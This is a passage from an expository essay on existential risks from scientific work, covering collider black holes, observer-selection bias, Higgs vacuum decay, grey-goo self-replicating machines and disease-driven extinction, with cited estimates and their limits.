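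This argument is the best reply to the problem of fast-moving products. CERN's *Safety of the LHC*, which presents the laboratory's official case, relies on it. The laboratory's safety assessment group reviewed that case in 2008. The argument depends on models of how black holes grow and how dense stars capture them. Even if those models were wrong, the LHC would be dangerous only if the arguments about decay and charge were wrong too.

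No one has yet detected a black hole made by the LHC. Actu Alt Plus' *10 millions de milliards de collisions au LHC* (2026) reports that CMS, one of the LHC's main detectors, found none in collisions recorded from 2016 to 2018. This rules out their production up to 11.4 TeV, or 88 per cent of the energy available.

In May 2026, CERN's council chose an electron–positron collider, the FCC-ee, as the preferred successor to the LHC, and it expects to make a final decision in 2028, according to Heise's *CERN Council Decides on Strategy Update* (2026). The FCC-ee's collisions would have far less energy than the LHC's, so it raises no new question of this kind. A proton collider proposed for later would reach about 100 TeV.

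Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, examined a collider of that energy on the assumption that black holes never evaporate. They ruled out charged black holes. *Microscopic Black Hole Events in Future Hadron Colliders* (2024) reports their finding that neutral ones, in theories with more than six dimensions, would take longer than the lifetime of the Solar System to grow to a dangerous size. For the other theories, the safety argument depends more heavily on evidence from dense stars. No comparable assessment seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

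A new safety assessment would be worth having before anyone builds the 100 TeV proton collider, because the cosmic-ray argument has a smaller margin at that energy. A cosmic-ray proton needs about 5 million TeV to match the collider's collisions, one-sixtieth of the energy of the most energetic cosmic ray recorded. But physicists don't know whether the most energetic cosmic rays are single protons or heavier nuclei. If they are iron nuclei, 56 protons and neutrons share the energy, and the record cosmic ray would barely match the collider. Under the same assumption, the margin for the LHC is still a factor of more than 50.

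### Survivor bias

All these arguments rely on things that have survived, and people could not have observed the destruction of their own planet. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that even if cosmic disasters typically sterilised a region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would still find themselves on a planet that had so far escaped. The Earth's survival alone is therefore little evidence of how common such disasters are. This bias, called an observer selection effect, arises because only survivors can examine the evidence.

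For strange matter and black holes, we can instead look at other objects whose destruction would not have killed us. The other planets still exist, and many stars are more than ten billion years old. Vacuum decay is harder to assess because its effects would spread at almost the speed of light, so nobody could see a destroyed region before being destroyed too.

Tegmark and Bostrom instead use the date at which the Earth formed. Suppose disasters wipe out regions of space at random, and that a region lasts τ years on average. Its chance of lasting t years is then exp(−t/τ). If τ is a billion years, a region is about 20 times as likely to last six billion years as nine billion. Most observers would therefore live on planets that formed early in the universe's history.

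The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom used an estimate of when habitable planets formed to calculate how surprising so late a date would be for different values of τ, the average time between natural disasters of this kind at a given place. They ruled out any τ below 2.5 billion years with 95 per cent confidence, and below 1.1 billion with 99.9 per cent confidence. This means such disasters strike a given place at most about once per billion years. The Brookhaven review had suggested that nature produces the relevant collisions at least a thousand times as often as colliders do. If that is right, the risk from colliders is below 10⁻¹² a year.

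*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that the Earth's formation date can't be used to limit estimates of how often planetary catastrophes happen in general. A strangelet that destroys one planet doesn't prevent another from forming nearby later, so frequent strangelet disasters would not make observers more likely to find themselves on early planets. The objection is sound, but it doesn't apply to vacuum decay, which would destroy the whole region in which later planets might have formed. For the other disasters, the limits have to come from the evidence of surviving planets and stars.

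The bound also covers only processes that can start naturally. Tegmark and Bostrom say it doesn't apply to disasters that become possible only with new technology, such as engineered microorganisms.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

In a talk at Oxford, Mangano spoke of probabilities of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Ord and colleagues argue against taking such a number at face value. A safety report gives the chance of disaster if its argument is sound, but the chance that the argument contains a mistake may be much larger.

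Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report estimates the risk of disaster at one in a billion. Suppose one argument of this quality in a thousand is unsound, and that the chance of disaster when the argument is unsound is also one in a thousand. The possibility of an unsound argument then adds one in a million to the risk, so the total is about a thousand times the report's estimate. If the estimate were 10⁻⁴⁰ instead, the total would still be about one in a million.

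A failure rate of one in a thousand is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Dar and colleagues' strangelet argument has about 30 steps, and a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance that the argument fails somewhere. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected its safety case for survivor bias.

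The chance of disaster if the argument fails is much harder to estimate, and the one in a thousand in the example is only an illustration. Most mistakes in a safety argument would leave the experiment harmless. For instance, an error in calculating how fast black holes grow would not create extra dimensions or stop Hawking radiation. Someone who thinks the mechanism is wildly implausible can reasonably use a far smaller number. Bethe had this kind of confidence about the atmosphere because he thought no plausible explosion could create the necessary conditions. But that judgement needs separate support, which extra zeros in the original calculation do not provide.

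The formula also doesn't rule out every experiment for which someone can imagine a catastrophe. Ord and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but there is no known mechanism by which it could, and not dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are mistaken and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10 per cent raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

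The most useful way to guard against a mistaken argument is to add another that doesn't share its weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Giddings and Mangano's case is stronger for combining several arguments, but these share some assumptions about physics, so the chance that all of them fail is higher than the product of their separate chances.

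## Vacuum decay

Empty space contains fields. A field is a quantity that has a value at every point, as temperature does throughout a room. Particles are ripples in fields. A photon is a ripple in the electromagnetic field, and a Higgs boson is a ripple in the Higgs field. Without ripples, the fields would still exist, each resting at some value. That value is zero for most fields, but the Higgs field rests well above zero everywhere in the universe. Electrons, quarks and several other particles get their masses by interacting with it.

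A field's energy can be pictured as a landscape in which each position is a value of the field, and the height of the ground is the energy that a cubic metre of space holds at that value. The field settles at the bottom of a valley, and physicists call this resting state a vacuum. If a deeper valley lies beyond a ridge, the first one is a false vacuum. Small disturbances in a false vacuum die away, so its inhabitants might never notice anything odd.

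Enough heat could carry the field over the ridge, or the field could tunnel through it. *Primordial Black Holes and Higgs Vacuum Decay* (Gregory, 2023) explains that a quantum particle without enough energy to climb a barrier still has a small chance of appearing on the other side, and that this chance falls exponentially as the barrier gets wider or higher. The same holds for fields. Either way, the change begins in one small region, as a bubble of the lower-energy vacuum.

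### The critical radius

*Destroying the universe*, an essay on whether a civilization could set off vacuum decay, compares the process to opening a fizzy drink. The carbon dioxide would have less energy as a gas, but it doesn't all come out at once, because forming a bubble's surface takes energy. A very small bubble has a lot of surface for its volume, so it dissolves again.

Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, works out the size at which a vacuum bubble starts to grow. Let σ be the energy of each unit of area of the bubble's wall, and ε the energy that each unit of volume releases by changing to the new vacuum. A bubble of radius R at rest then has energy

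E(R) = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε.

The first term is the cost of the wall and the second is the gain from the interior. The cost dominates while R is small, so the energy rises as the bubble gets bigger. It stops rising where the slope, 8πRσ − 4πR²ε, is zero, which happens at

R = 2σ/ε.

A bubble at rest shrinks if its radius is smaller than the critical radius and grows if it is larger. Forming a bubble of the critical radius takes an energy of 16πσ³/3ε², which heat or a collision might in principle supply.

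Tunnelling conserves energy, so a bubble that forms this way must have zero total energy. Setting E(R) to zero gives R = 3σ/ε, which is 1.5 times the radius at which E(R) peaks. In units where the speed of light and Planck's constant (divided by 2π) are both 1, the chance of such a bubble forming is roughly exp(−27π²σ⁴/2ε³). This chance is extremely sensitive to the wall tension σ, since doubling σ makes the exponent 16 times as large.

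Once a bubble tunnels into existence at radius R₀, its radius grows as R = √(R₀² + c²t²), a standard result that Rossi (2025) rederives in *Vacuum Decay around Black Holes formed from Collapse*. In the time light takes to travel ten times the starting radius, the wall reaches 99.5 per cent of the speed of light. A flash of light that leaves the wall at the start never gets more than R₀ ahead of it. For the bubbles that physicists worry about, R₀ is far smaller than a proton, so nobody would have any warning. The bubble also wouldn't run out of energy, because its energy comes from the vacuum it expands into.

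Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia asked in 1980 what would remain inside a bubble of the new vacuum. The constants of nature would be different there, so "not only is life as we know it impossible, so is chemistry", as *Destroying the universe* quotes them. They had hoped that the new vacuum might in time support other structures "capable of knowing joy". But when they included gravity, they found that the interior of a bubble with negative energy density, which decay from a vacuum like ours would produce, collapses into a singularity. The bubble's wall keeps expanding, so the collapse doesn't save anyone outside.

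### Why our vacuum might be false

The best-studied reason to suspect that our vacuum is not the lowest-energy state comes from the Higgs field. Physicists measure the field's value in GeV (billions of electronvolts; one GeV is slightly more than the energy in a proton's mass). At very large values h, the energy density is about λh⁴/4, where λ measures how strongly the Higgs field interacts with itself. λ changes with the energy scale, and the top quark, the heaviest known particle, pushes it down as the scale rises. In the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, λ seems to fall below zero at around 10¹⁰ GeV. Beyond that point, the energy density falls toward a minimum lower than that of our vacuum.

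Whether λ becomes negative depends on the masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark and on the strength of the strong nuclear force. The Higgs mass is about 125.25 GeV, the value that *Saving or Destroying the Universe with Axion-Like Particles* (2025) uses. According to the review *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026), the vacuum is completely stable if the top quark's mass is below 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV. Zhang (2026), in *Gauge Field Fluctuations Protect the Higgs Vacuum When a Small Universe Begins*, cites a measured mass of 172.60 ± 0.27 GeV. At face value, this is about two standard deviations above the limit, so the vacuum is not completely stable.

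The comparison is complicated because experimenters extract the top quark's mass in several ways that don't define it identically. In the review, the standard average and a measurement by the CMS experiment are within about one standard deviation of the border, but another determination is 2.6 standard deviations above it. So the Standard Model probably implies a false vacuum, but nobody can yet exclude a stable one.

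A false vacuum can still last a very long time. *Scale-invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model* (Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz, 2017) gives the first complete calculation of the lifetime, 10¹⁶¹ years, with a 68 per cent range of 10¹⁰² to 10³²¹ years and 95 per cent confidence that it exceeds 10⁶⁵. The range is wide because the lifetime depends exponentially on quantities that experiments have measured only to within a fraction of a per cent or so. Even 10⁶⁵ years is more than 10⁵⁴ times the present age of the universe. The paper estimates the chance that a bubble should already have formed somewhere in our past light cone (the region from which light has had time to reach us) at about 10⁻⁶⁰⁶.

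Chigusa, Moroi and Shoji published another calculation of the Standard Model decay rate in 2018, and Baratella and colleagues revisited it in 2024. The measured inputs have also changed. Andreassen and colleagues used a top mass of 173.1 ± 0.6 GeV, with the stability border at 171.18 GeV, and reported that the data excluded complete stability with 99.3 per cent confidence. They estimated that excluding it at three standard deviations would require a top-mass error below 0.25 GeV. Zhang's figure is nearly that precise, but the measured mass and the border are now closer together, so the extra precision hasn't settled whether the vacuum is completely stable.

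All this assumes that the Standard Model holds at energies about a million times higher than any collider has reached. Unknown particles could change the answer in either direction:

- *Predictive hadronic axion models from asymptotically safe quantum gravity* (2026) examines two theories with axions, hypothetical light particles, and finds that both lengthen the lifetime by several orders of magnitude.
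- In *A new connection between WIMP dark matter and the hierarchy problem* (2025), the particles proposed as dark matter would make the vacuum decay in less than the age of the universe unless something else altered the energy landscape.
- Supersymmetry, which gives each known particle a heavier partner, removes this particular instability in its simplest version. But the review of top-quark physics notes that it can create other deep valleys, in fields that the Standard Model doesn't have.

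The universe's survival rules out theories in which the vacuum should already have decayed, but a lower-energy vacuum could still exist behind a high energy barrier. Andreassen and colleagues point out that new physics at arbitrarily high energies can open another route for tunnelling, so no foreseeable experiment could show that our vacuum is the lowest-energy one.

### Bubbles in the laboratory

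Because nobody can check these tunnelling rates by waiting for the real vacuum to decay, experimenters have built small systems that obey similar equations. In 2024 Alessandro Zenesini and colleagues reported an experiment in Trento with a cloud of ultracold sodium atoms, each of which could be in either of two internal states. They prepared the cloud in a state that was stable against small disturbances but didn't have the lowest energy, and watched bubbles of the lower-energy state appear. The time the bubbles took to appear varied with the height of the energy barrier much as the theory of false vacuum decay predicts.

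In 2025 Jaka Vodeb and colleagues used a quantum annealer, a machine with 5,564 superconducting quantum bits, to imitate a false vacuum in one dimension. They were able to follow bubbles forming and interacting, a process that is very hard to calculate on an ordinary computer.

These experiments can test whether physicists calculate bubble formation correctly, including the effects of heat and of collisions between bubbles. They can't measure the Higgs field's energy landscape, so they provide no evidence about whether our own vacuum is false. They are also harmless, because the "vacuum" is only a state of the atoms or circuits and a bubble can't spread beyond them.

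### Why high energy is not enough

*A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* lists Hut and Rees's *How stable is our vacuum?* (1983) as the first work to raise the possibility that people might trigger the decay themselves. Hut and Rees applied the cosmic-ray argument to rays that meet head-on in space, as a collider's beams do.

Such collisions are rare, but the past light cone is so large that the cosmic-ray flux Strumia gives implies roughly 10¹⁵ of them above a billion GeV. The number falls with the sixth power of the energy, and the most energetic collision so far probably reached about 10¹¹ GeV, some seven million times the energy of the LHC. Tegmark and Bostrom allowed for the fact that nobody could have observed a fatal collision. This correction weakens the case for collider safety somewhat but leaves a huge margin for any collider now under discussion.

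The maximum of 10¹¹ GeV is also above the point at which the Higgs field would become unstable. Natural processes have reached such energies without harm, but this does not show that the energies are safe, because Strumia shows that triggering decay depends mainly on how the energy is arranged. The smallest bubble that would grow needs a total of only about 500 joules, roughly what a 100-watt light bulb uses in five seconds and ten times the energy of the record cosmic ray. The difficulty is that this energy has to take the form of about a thousand Higgs quanta, overlapping and in step, within a region billions of times smaller than a proton.

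Two colliding particles almost never produce such an arrangement. Strumia estimates that the chance contains a factor of roughly e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, similar to the chance that the bubble forms without a collision. Cosmic rays may collide far more often near the objects that accelerate them than in open space. Strumia's most generous assumptions give e¹⁶⁰ collisions at the relevant energies, for which the expected number of bubbles would still be only about 10⁻³⁶⁵.

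Some physicists had suspected that the number of ways to produce many Higgs bosons at once grows so fast that it cancels this suppression, an idea known as "Higgsplosion". The approximation behind it breaks down just where the effect would become large, and Strumia cites a later calculation without that approximation in which the suppression remains. Smashing many particles together at random wouldn't make decay likely either, because the resulting fireball gives the Higgs field extra energy at large values. This raises the barrier, and decay stays exponentially slow at every temperature.

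We therefore have a better reason than survival alone to believe that ordinary collisions are safe. But in the same analysis, Strumia finds that three cosmic rays may sometimes have collided at once near their sources, while a thousand never have. So the cosmic-ray record can't show whether it would be safe to collide a thousand quanta deliberately, if someone could arrange it.

### Black holes as seeds

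Burda, Gregory and Moss (2015) proposed in *Vacuum metastability with black holes* that a tiny black hole could help start vacuum decay, much as a small imperfection on the side of a glass helps a bubble form in a fizzy drink by supplying part of the bubble's surface. Their calculation suggested that a small enough hole would probably set off the decay before it evaporated. Gregory later wrote in a review that the effect is strongest for holes of around a gram, where decay can be some ten billion times as fast as evaporation.

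The only natural source of such light holes would be larger ones left over from the early universe, which shrink as they give off Hawking radiation. *Higgs boson cosmology* (2015) describes one that starts at about 10¹² kilograms and takes a few billion years to reach the dangerous size. *Higgs Cosmology and Dark Matter* (2018) concludes from the universe's survival that if the Higgs vacuum is false, our past light cone can't contain any black hole lighter than that. Finding one evaporating would show either that the vacuum is stable or that black holes don't seed its decay.

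The main objection is that the original method assumes the wrong temperature around the black hole. According to *Black holes don't source fast Higgs vacuum decay* (2022), it describes a hole surrounded by gas as hot as the hole itself, filling all of space, but a real hole radiates into cold, nearly empty space. Defenders tried to address this in *On catalyzed vacuum decay around a radiating black hole* (2020), which accounted for the radiation weakening with distance and still found that tiny holes threaten the Higgs vacuum. *Black hole induced false vacuum decay* (2021) then set out a method that treats the two situations separately, and later results have mostly counted against the proposal.

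Geller and Telem (2026), in *Dissipative Losses In Black Hole-Induced Vacuum Decay*, found that when a hot black hole throws a bubble outward, the fast-moving wall radiates most of its energy almost immediately. If the wall kept its initial speed, the bubble could coast over the energy barrier and grow without tunnelling. Instead, the bubble stalls below the critical radius and has to tunnel the rest of the way, so its chance of growing remains exponentially small.

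Gazizov, Gorbunov and Levkov (2026), in *False vacuum decay around black holes*, calculated the decay rate from first principles for a simple field. The chance of decay is e^(−N), where N is 91 in empty space, in the units of their model. Near a black hole of the most effective size, N falls to 48, making decay much more likely. For smaller and hotter holes, N rises again to between 52 and 65. The radiation from a very small hole is intense but thins out quickly with distance, so it can't heat a region big enough for a bubble to form.

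Rossi studied holes formed by collapsing matter and found that the exponent returns fully to its empty-space value as the hole gets smaller. The two calculations disagree about this limit, and both use simpler energy landscapes than the Higgs field's. But neither gives an exponent near zero, which fast decay would require. Even if the Higgs exponent of about 1,000 also fell by half, the chance would still be around 10⁻²¹⁷. Gazizov and colleagues think the case for seeding is "most likely incorrect" for the Higgs field too, and their view now looks better supported.

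### Deliberate triggering

Strumia also considers whether someone could build the bubble on purpose, and calls the discussion futuristic and unrealistic. One scheme would collide muons with antimuons to make about a thousand Higgs bosons, all flying towards a single point. Each would need an energy of about a billion GeV and would travel less than a thousandth of a millimetre before decaying. Only a tiny fraction of the muon collisions would make a Higgs boson. *Destroying the universe* adds that the accelerator might have to be 25 times as long as the distance to the Moon, and that the debris from failed collisions would probably spoil the bubble. The bosons would also have to arrive as one coordinated wave, which separate collisions don't produce.

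In a 2026 update, Strumia proposes a scheme that avoids making the bosons one at a time. At least four beams of electrons, all spinning in the same direction relative to their motion, would meet at a point. Their combined charge would create a field strong enough to pull pairs of Higgs particles and antiparticles out of the vacuum. The field would trap the particles and expel the antiparticles. Each trapped particle would make the next more likely to appear in the same state, as photons do in a laser. In a simulation with favourable settings, a beam strength of 100 (in the model's units) started a growing bubble, but a strength of 90 did not. The beams would need about 20 million electrons carrying about 150 million joules in total, less than the energy in five litres of petrol. Strumia warns that small numerical factors decide the outcome and that the simulation left out several effects,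 so it is unsettled whether the scheme could work even in principle.

*Destroying the universe* puts the chance that an advanced civilization could trigger vacuum decay at about 25 per cent, counting civilizations that command a whole galaxy. This combines a 10 per cent chance through the Higgs field and a 16 per cent chance through other false vacua that a theory of quantum gravity might permit, with a slight overlap between the two. The Higgs figure includes the black-hole route, for which the author imagines accelerators almost as long as the radius of the Milky Way. All these numbers are one person's judgement. The 16 per cent figure has the weaker basis, since the author knows of no detailed study of how anyone would trigger such a decay. The essay doesn't discuss the electron scheme, which might raise the Higgs figure a little.

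If someone did create a bubble, stopping it would be close to hopeless. Strumia imagines hitting its whole surface with beams intense enough to hold back the wall. In one of the milder cases, the defenders would have about 10⁻²⁵ seconds before holding it back took more energy than the bubble had released. Shelters and colonies on other planets would be useless. People would escape only if they were so far away that the expansion of the universe kept the wall from ever reaching them, and getting that far would require a long head start at nearly the speed of light.

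Vacuum decay leaves less room for defence or refuge than any other process on the list. But among the candidates that physics hasn't excluded, it also has the least evidence that people could ever start it. Strumia's electron beams would need particles about seven million times as energetic as the LHC's protons, and would have to bring them together in a space billions of times smaller than a proton.

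## Self-replicating machines

Nobody knows whether a vacuum bubble could form, but every living cell shows that a collection of molecules can copy itself. In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, John von Neumann asked whether a machine could copy itself too. Organisms reproduce without getting simpler, but machines seem unable to. A machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of its product, as well as equipment for following the description, so each machine should be simpler than the one that built it, and the line should soon end.

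Von Neumann's solution starts with a machine, A, that builds whatever its instructions describe. A second machine, B, copies any instructions it receives. A controller, C, makes A build a new machine and B copy the instructions, then puts the copy into the new machine and releases it. If the instructions describe A, B and C, the three machines together reproduce themselves. The instructions don't have to describe themselves, because B copies them without interpreting them. Von Neumann compared them to a gene, five years before biologists worked out the structure of DNA.

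Von Neumann concluded that machines below a minimum level of complexity can only build simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves or more complex. A dangerous replicator would have to exceed that level and have an R above 1.

Von Neumann's machine floats in a reservoir stocked with about a dozen kinds of ready-made part, whereas a forest contains plenty of carbon but no ready-made motors. In 1995 Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published a working computer simulation of von Neumann's design, with slightly altered rules. It needed 63 billion steps to make one copy, even though the simulated world supplied every part.

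### Grey goo

*From Idea to Reality*, a history of early work on self-reproducing machines, credits von Neumann with the idea that such a machine could also serve as a general-purpose factory. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) write that the physicist Freeman Dyson, who lectured on the subject in 1972, was perhaps one of the first scientists to worry about replicators that feed on the natural environment.

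K. Eric Drexler imagined these machines at the scale of molecules in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The book describes "assemblers", devices that would guide chemical reactions by positioning reactive molecules precisely. An assembler that could build almost anything could build another assembler. Drexler warned that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" might spread on the wind like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the grey goo problem, although the machines need not be grey or gooey. The name was meant to suggest that machines could destroy all life without being interesting themselves.

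### How fast could it spread?

Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, made the first systematic estimate in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). He first considers where the machines would get material and energy. The usual designs consist largely of diamond-like carbon. Living matter is about 23 per cent carbon by weight and also stores chemical energy, so it could supply both material and fuel. Ordinary rock contains very little carbon, and its natural radioactivity would provide at most a few trillionths of the power the machines need.

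Freitas estimates that the simplest machine able to do this would have about 70 million atoms and take at least 100 seconds to copy itself. If food were always within reach, the descendants of one machine could consume the living world in about two hours.

A shortage of sulphur could slow self-replicating machines. The designs of the time contained far more of it than living things do, and waiting for enough could make copying up to 41 times slower, though a designer might choose other materials. Machines drifting on the wind would also need about a month to get around the world from a single starting point, but someone who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could reduce that to 40 minutes. An accident would probably start in one place, so travel time would slow an accident much more than an attack.

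The most important limit is waste heat. Freitas expects that building a kilogram of machines would release about 100 megajoules, roughly the energy in three litres of petrol. In the last doubling, the machines would convert the remaining half of the living world. Freitas calculated how long this doubling would have to take to keep the Earth's surface below a given temperature:

| Warming of the Earth's surface | Last doubling, at 100 megajoules per kilogram | Last doubling, at 0.1 megajoules per kilogram |
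|---|---|---|
| 4°C | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 19°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 92°C (water boils) | 12 days | 17 minutes |

The 0.1-megajoule figures assume chemistry that wastes almost no energy, and Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it. He concludes that with ordinary chemistry, machines that warmed the Earth by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster machines would run hotter and be easier to detect.

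The 20 months is probably too long, however. The times in the 100-megajoule column imply about 5 × 10²³ joules of waste heat, but Freitas estimates elsewhere that burning all living matter would release only about 10²³ joules. Sunlight can't supply the extra heat, because it warms the ground whether or not machines use it first. If the waste heat can't exceed the energy stored in living matter, the time falls from 20 months to about four. Freitas also assumed twice as much living carbon as the 550 billion tonnes in the more recent estimate, and correcting for that leaves about two months. People would still notice, but they would have much less time to invent a defence.

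The warning also depends on where the heat goes. The oceans could absorb all of it and warm by only about 0.01°C, but Freitas expects most of it to stay near the machines because air conducts heat poorly. He estimates that if the machines consumed the living world over six months, the temperature would differ by about 4°C across the lowest centimetre of air, enough for satellites to detect.

Machines could limit their heat by working slowly, but then plants would have time to grow back. Freitas estimates that the machines would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of living matter a year to outpace regrowth. At that pace, destruction would take many years, and people could find the machines in that time by sampling soil and water. He recommends continuous infrared surveillance from satellites, research into defences, and an immediate international moratorium on building artificial foraging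 replicators.

Freitas's reassurance is weakest for what he calls "gray dust", airborne machines that run on sunlight and take their carbon from the air. They could do enough damage by blocking the sun, without consuming any plants. He calculates that a single machine and its copies could darken the sky completely in two days, not counting the time needed to spread around the world. Existing instruments could detect a 1 per cent dimming, but total darkness would follow only three and a half hours later. More sensitive dust monitors might give an earlier warning. As a defence, he proposes a fleet of tiny robots carrying a net around the whole planet, which would need about 24 hours to sweep the atmosphere once. The robots would have to be ready before the attack, and nobody can build them yet.

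### Why an accident is unlikely

These calculations start with a machine that can already survive in the wild. Freitas thought such a machine was highly unlikely to arise solely by accident, because designing it would take a long and deliberate effort. He made an exception for experiments meant to create artificial life, perhaps by letting designs evolve.

Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued in their 2004 paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that molecular manufacturing doesn't need self-replicating machines. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler summarised their message that non-replicating systems would be simpler and more efficient. He also complained that talk of grey goo had drawn attention away from more serious issues, including strategic competition.

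Drexler had described the alternative a year earlier in an exchange of letters with the chemist Richard Smalley, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler proposed a desktop "nanofactory" whose computers would control conveyors and positioning devices that join small parts into larger ones. It could make the parts of another nanofactory, so production could still grow exponentially. But each factory would depend on people for power and suitable chemicals, so its reproduction number in the open would be zero.

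A designer could also keep the instructions outside the machine and broadcast them to it. In von Neumann's scheme, this would mean building A and C without giving them a permanent copy of the plans. A machine that escaped could then not make another.

To turn a nanofactory into grey goo, engineers would have to give it the ability to find food, digest thousands of unfamiliar substances, survive the weather and carry its own plans. None of these abilities would help it make products, which is a good reason to expect that grey goo won't appear as a by-product of ordinary manufacturing. This reasoning doesn't apply to someone who wants a weapon.

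Freitas suggests that an attacker's best strategy would be to let the machines multiply quietly and then have them all stop copying and start destroying. He calculates that about 40 grams of machines spread through the body could kill a person in a second, while a milligram would take around 60 years. Defenders would therefore have a large advantage if they found the machines early. He estimates that they would need 10²¹ monitoring robots to check every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. These robots would take up only about 1,000 cubic metres, but someone would have to design, build and distribute them first. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* repeats his conclusion that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy.

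### Could anyone build an assembler?

Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought assemblers were physically impossible. In a 2001 article he argued that a machine placing individual atoms would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms involved in a reaction. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release the atoms they were moving.

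Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that build proteins) do precise chemistry without fingers.

Smalley accepted the comparison but objected that the enzymes we know work in water and can't make steel or a crystal of silicon. He argued that an assembler that worked in water would share many of the limits of living things, while one that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that mechanical positioning could do the work of water and enzymes by bringing molecules together at the right angle and keeping unwanted ones apart. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that the list of reactions that worked reliably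 would be "very, very short".

Neither Smalley nor Drexler proved his case. Smalley had shown that one kind of assembler wouldn't work and that others would be very hard to build, but not that all assemblers are impossible. Drexler's evidence for chemistry without water came mostly from theory and computer models. Drexler called for an independent scientific review, and Smalley ended by accusing him and the people around him of having "scared our children".

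Recent experiments give Drexler some support on the chemistry. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures* (Kirby, 2026) reports using a variant of the scanning tunnelling microscope to place pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on a silicon surface and to build carbon chains step by step. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), from the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies, describes adding carbon atoms to a silicon surface and removing silicon atoms from it at chosen positions. Both sets of reactions worked by mechanical positioning, without enzymes or water.

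But the list of reactions is still short, and Kirby calls complete control over where atoms go and how they bond "a central challenge". The experiments build small structures on a surface, whereas Freitas's simplest replicator would need about 70 million atoms in the right places and would have to find and process its own raw materials.

Larger robots have assembled copies of themselves from ready-made modules, and chemists have made molecules that copy themselves when supplied with suitable building blocks. Like von Neumann's automaton, both need someone to supply their components. Their R can exceed 1 in the laboratory but falls to zero when the components run out. Nobody has built an artificial machine that can copy itself from materials it finds in its natural surroundings.

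### Would anyone survive?

If someone did build a self-replicating machine, it could starve people it never reached, just as an organism that destroyed crops could. People in sealed shelters might outlast the machines if they had their own power and could grow food under artificial light, but the shelters would have to keep out machines smaller than a bacterium. A replicator that consumed only one material would be much less dangerous. Freitas thought the most likely early threat was a machine that consumed a uniform material, such as tyre rubber or asphalt. Regular monitoring and decontamination might control such a machine.

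### What remains of the danger

When Joy wrote his essay in 2000, grey goo was one of the main examples of how progress might destroy humanity. By 2004, Drexler, who had introduced the idea, was arguing that nobody needed to build the machines that would cause it. No calculation had ruled out these machines, as one had ruled out the burning atmosphere, and Drexler still thought the laws of physics permitted them. But the designs for useful machines no longer resembled the dangerous ones, so people could pursue molecular manufacturing for a very long time without ever making a free-living replicator.

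This makes grey goo a poor example of a disaster that progress must eventually lead to. The argument that someone will build it on purpose, given enough centuries, depends on people's motives and on how well others have prepared, and the original warning about laboratory accidents doesn't settle either.

Smalley's objection also does not rule out replicators based on living cells. He accepted that molecular machinery can do precise chemistry in water, and bacteria already use such machinery to copy themselves from material in the soil. An attacker who started with a bacterium would not need to invent an assembler.

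## Engineered organisms and mirror life

Many microbes feed, copy themselves and kill, but none has wiped out humanity, and disease rarely drives any species extinct. Smith, Sax and Lafferty (2006), in *Evidence for the Role of Infectious Disease in Species Extinction and Endangerment*, examined records of 833 plant and animal species that had died out since 1500 and found disease listed as a cause in fewer than 4 per cent of cases. The true share may be higher, because biologists seldom looked for disease in the older cases.

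### How a disease finishes off a species

A pathogen usually runs short of hosts before it can wipe out a species. Even an epidemic that kills nobody tends to stop before it has infected everyone, as the final-size equation predicts, and a deadly one also reduces the number of hosts left to infect. De Castro and Bolker (2005), in *Mechanisms of disease-induced extinction*, reviewed how some diseases cause extinction despite this limit. The conditions reported most often in field studies were a host population that was already small, so that chance could kill the last few survivors, and a reservoir, meaning another species or a place in which the pathogen persists. A pathogen with a reservoir doesn't depend on the dying species, so it can keep infecting it down to the last animal.

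Maclear's rat probably suffered from both. It lived only on Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean, and it disappeared soon after ships brought black rats there around 1900. *Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island* (Wyatt et al., 2008) reports DNA tests on museum specimens, which found trypanosomes (single-celled blood parasites) in some native rats collected after the black rats arrived, but in none collected before. The black rats carried the parasite too, so they could have kept infecting the native rats as those became rare. The timing is consistent with the parasite contributing to the extinction, though museum specimens can't prove what killed the animals.

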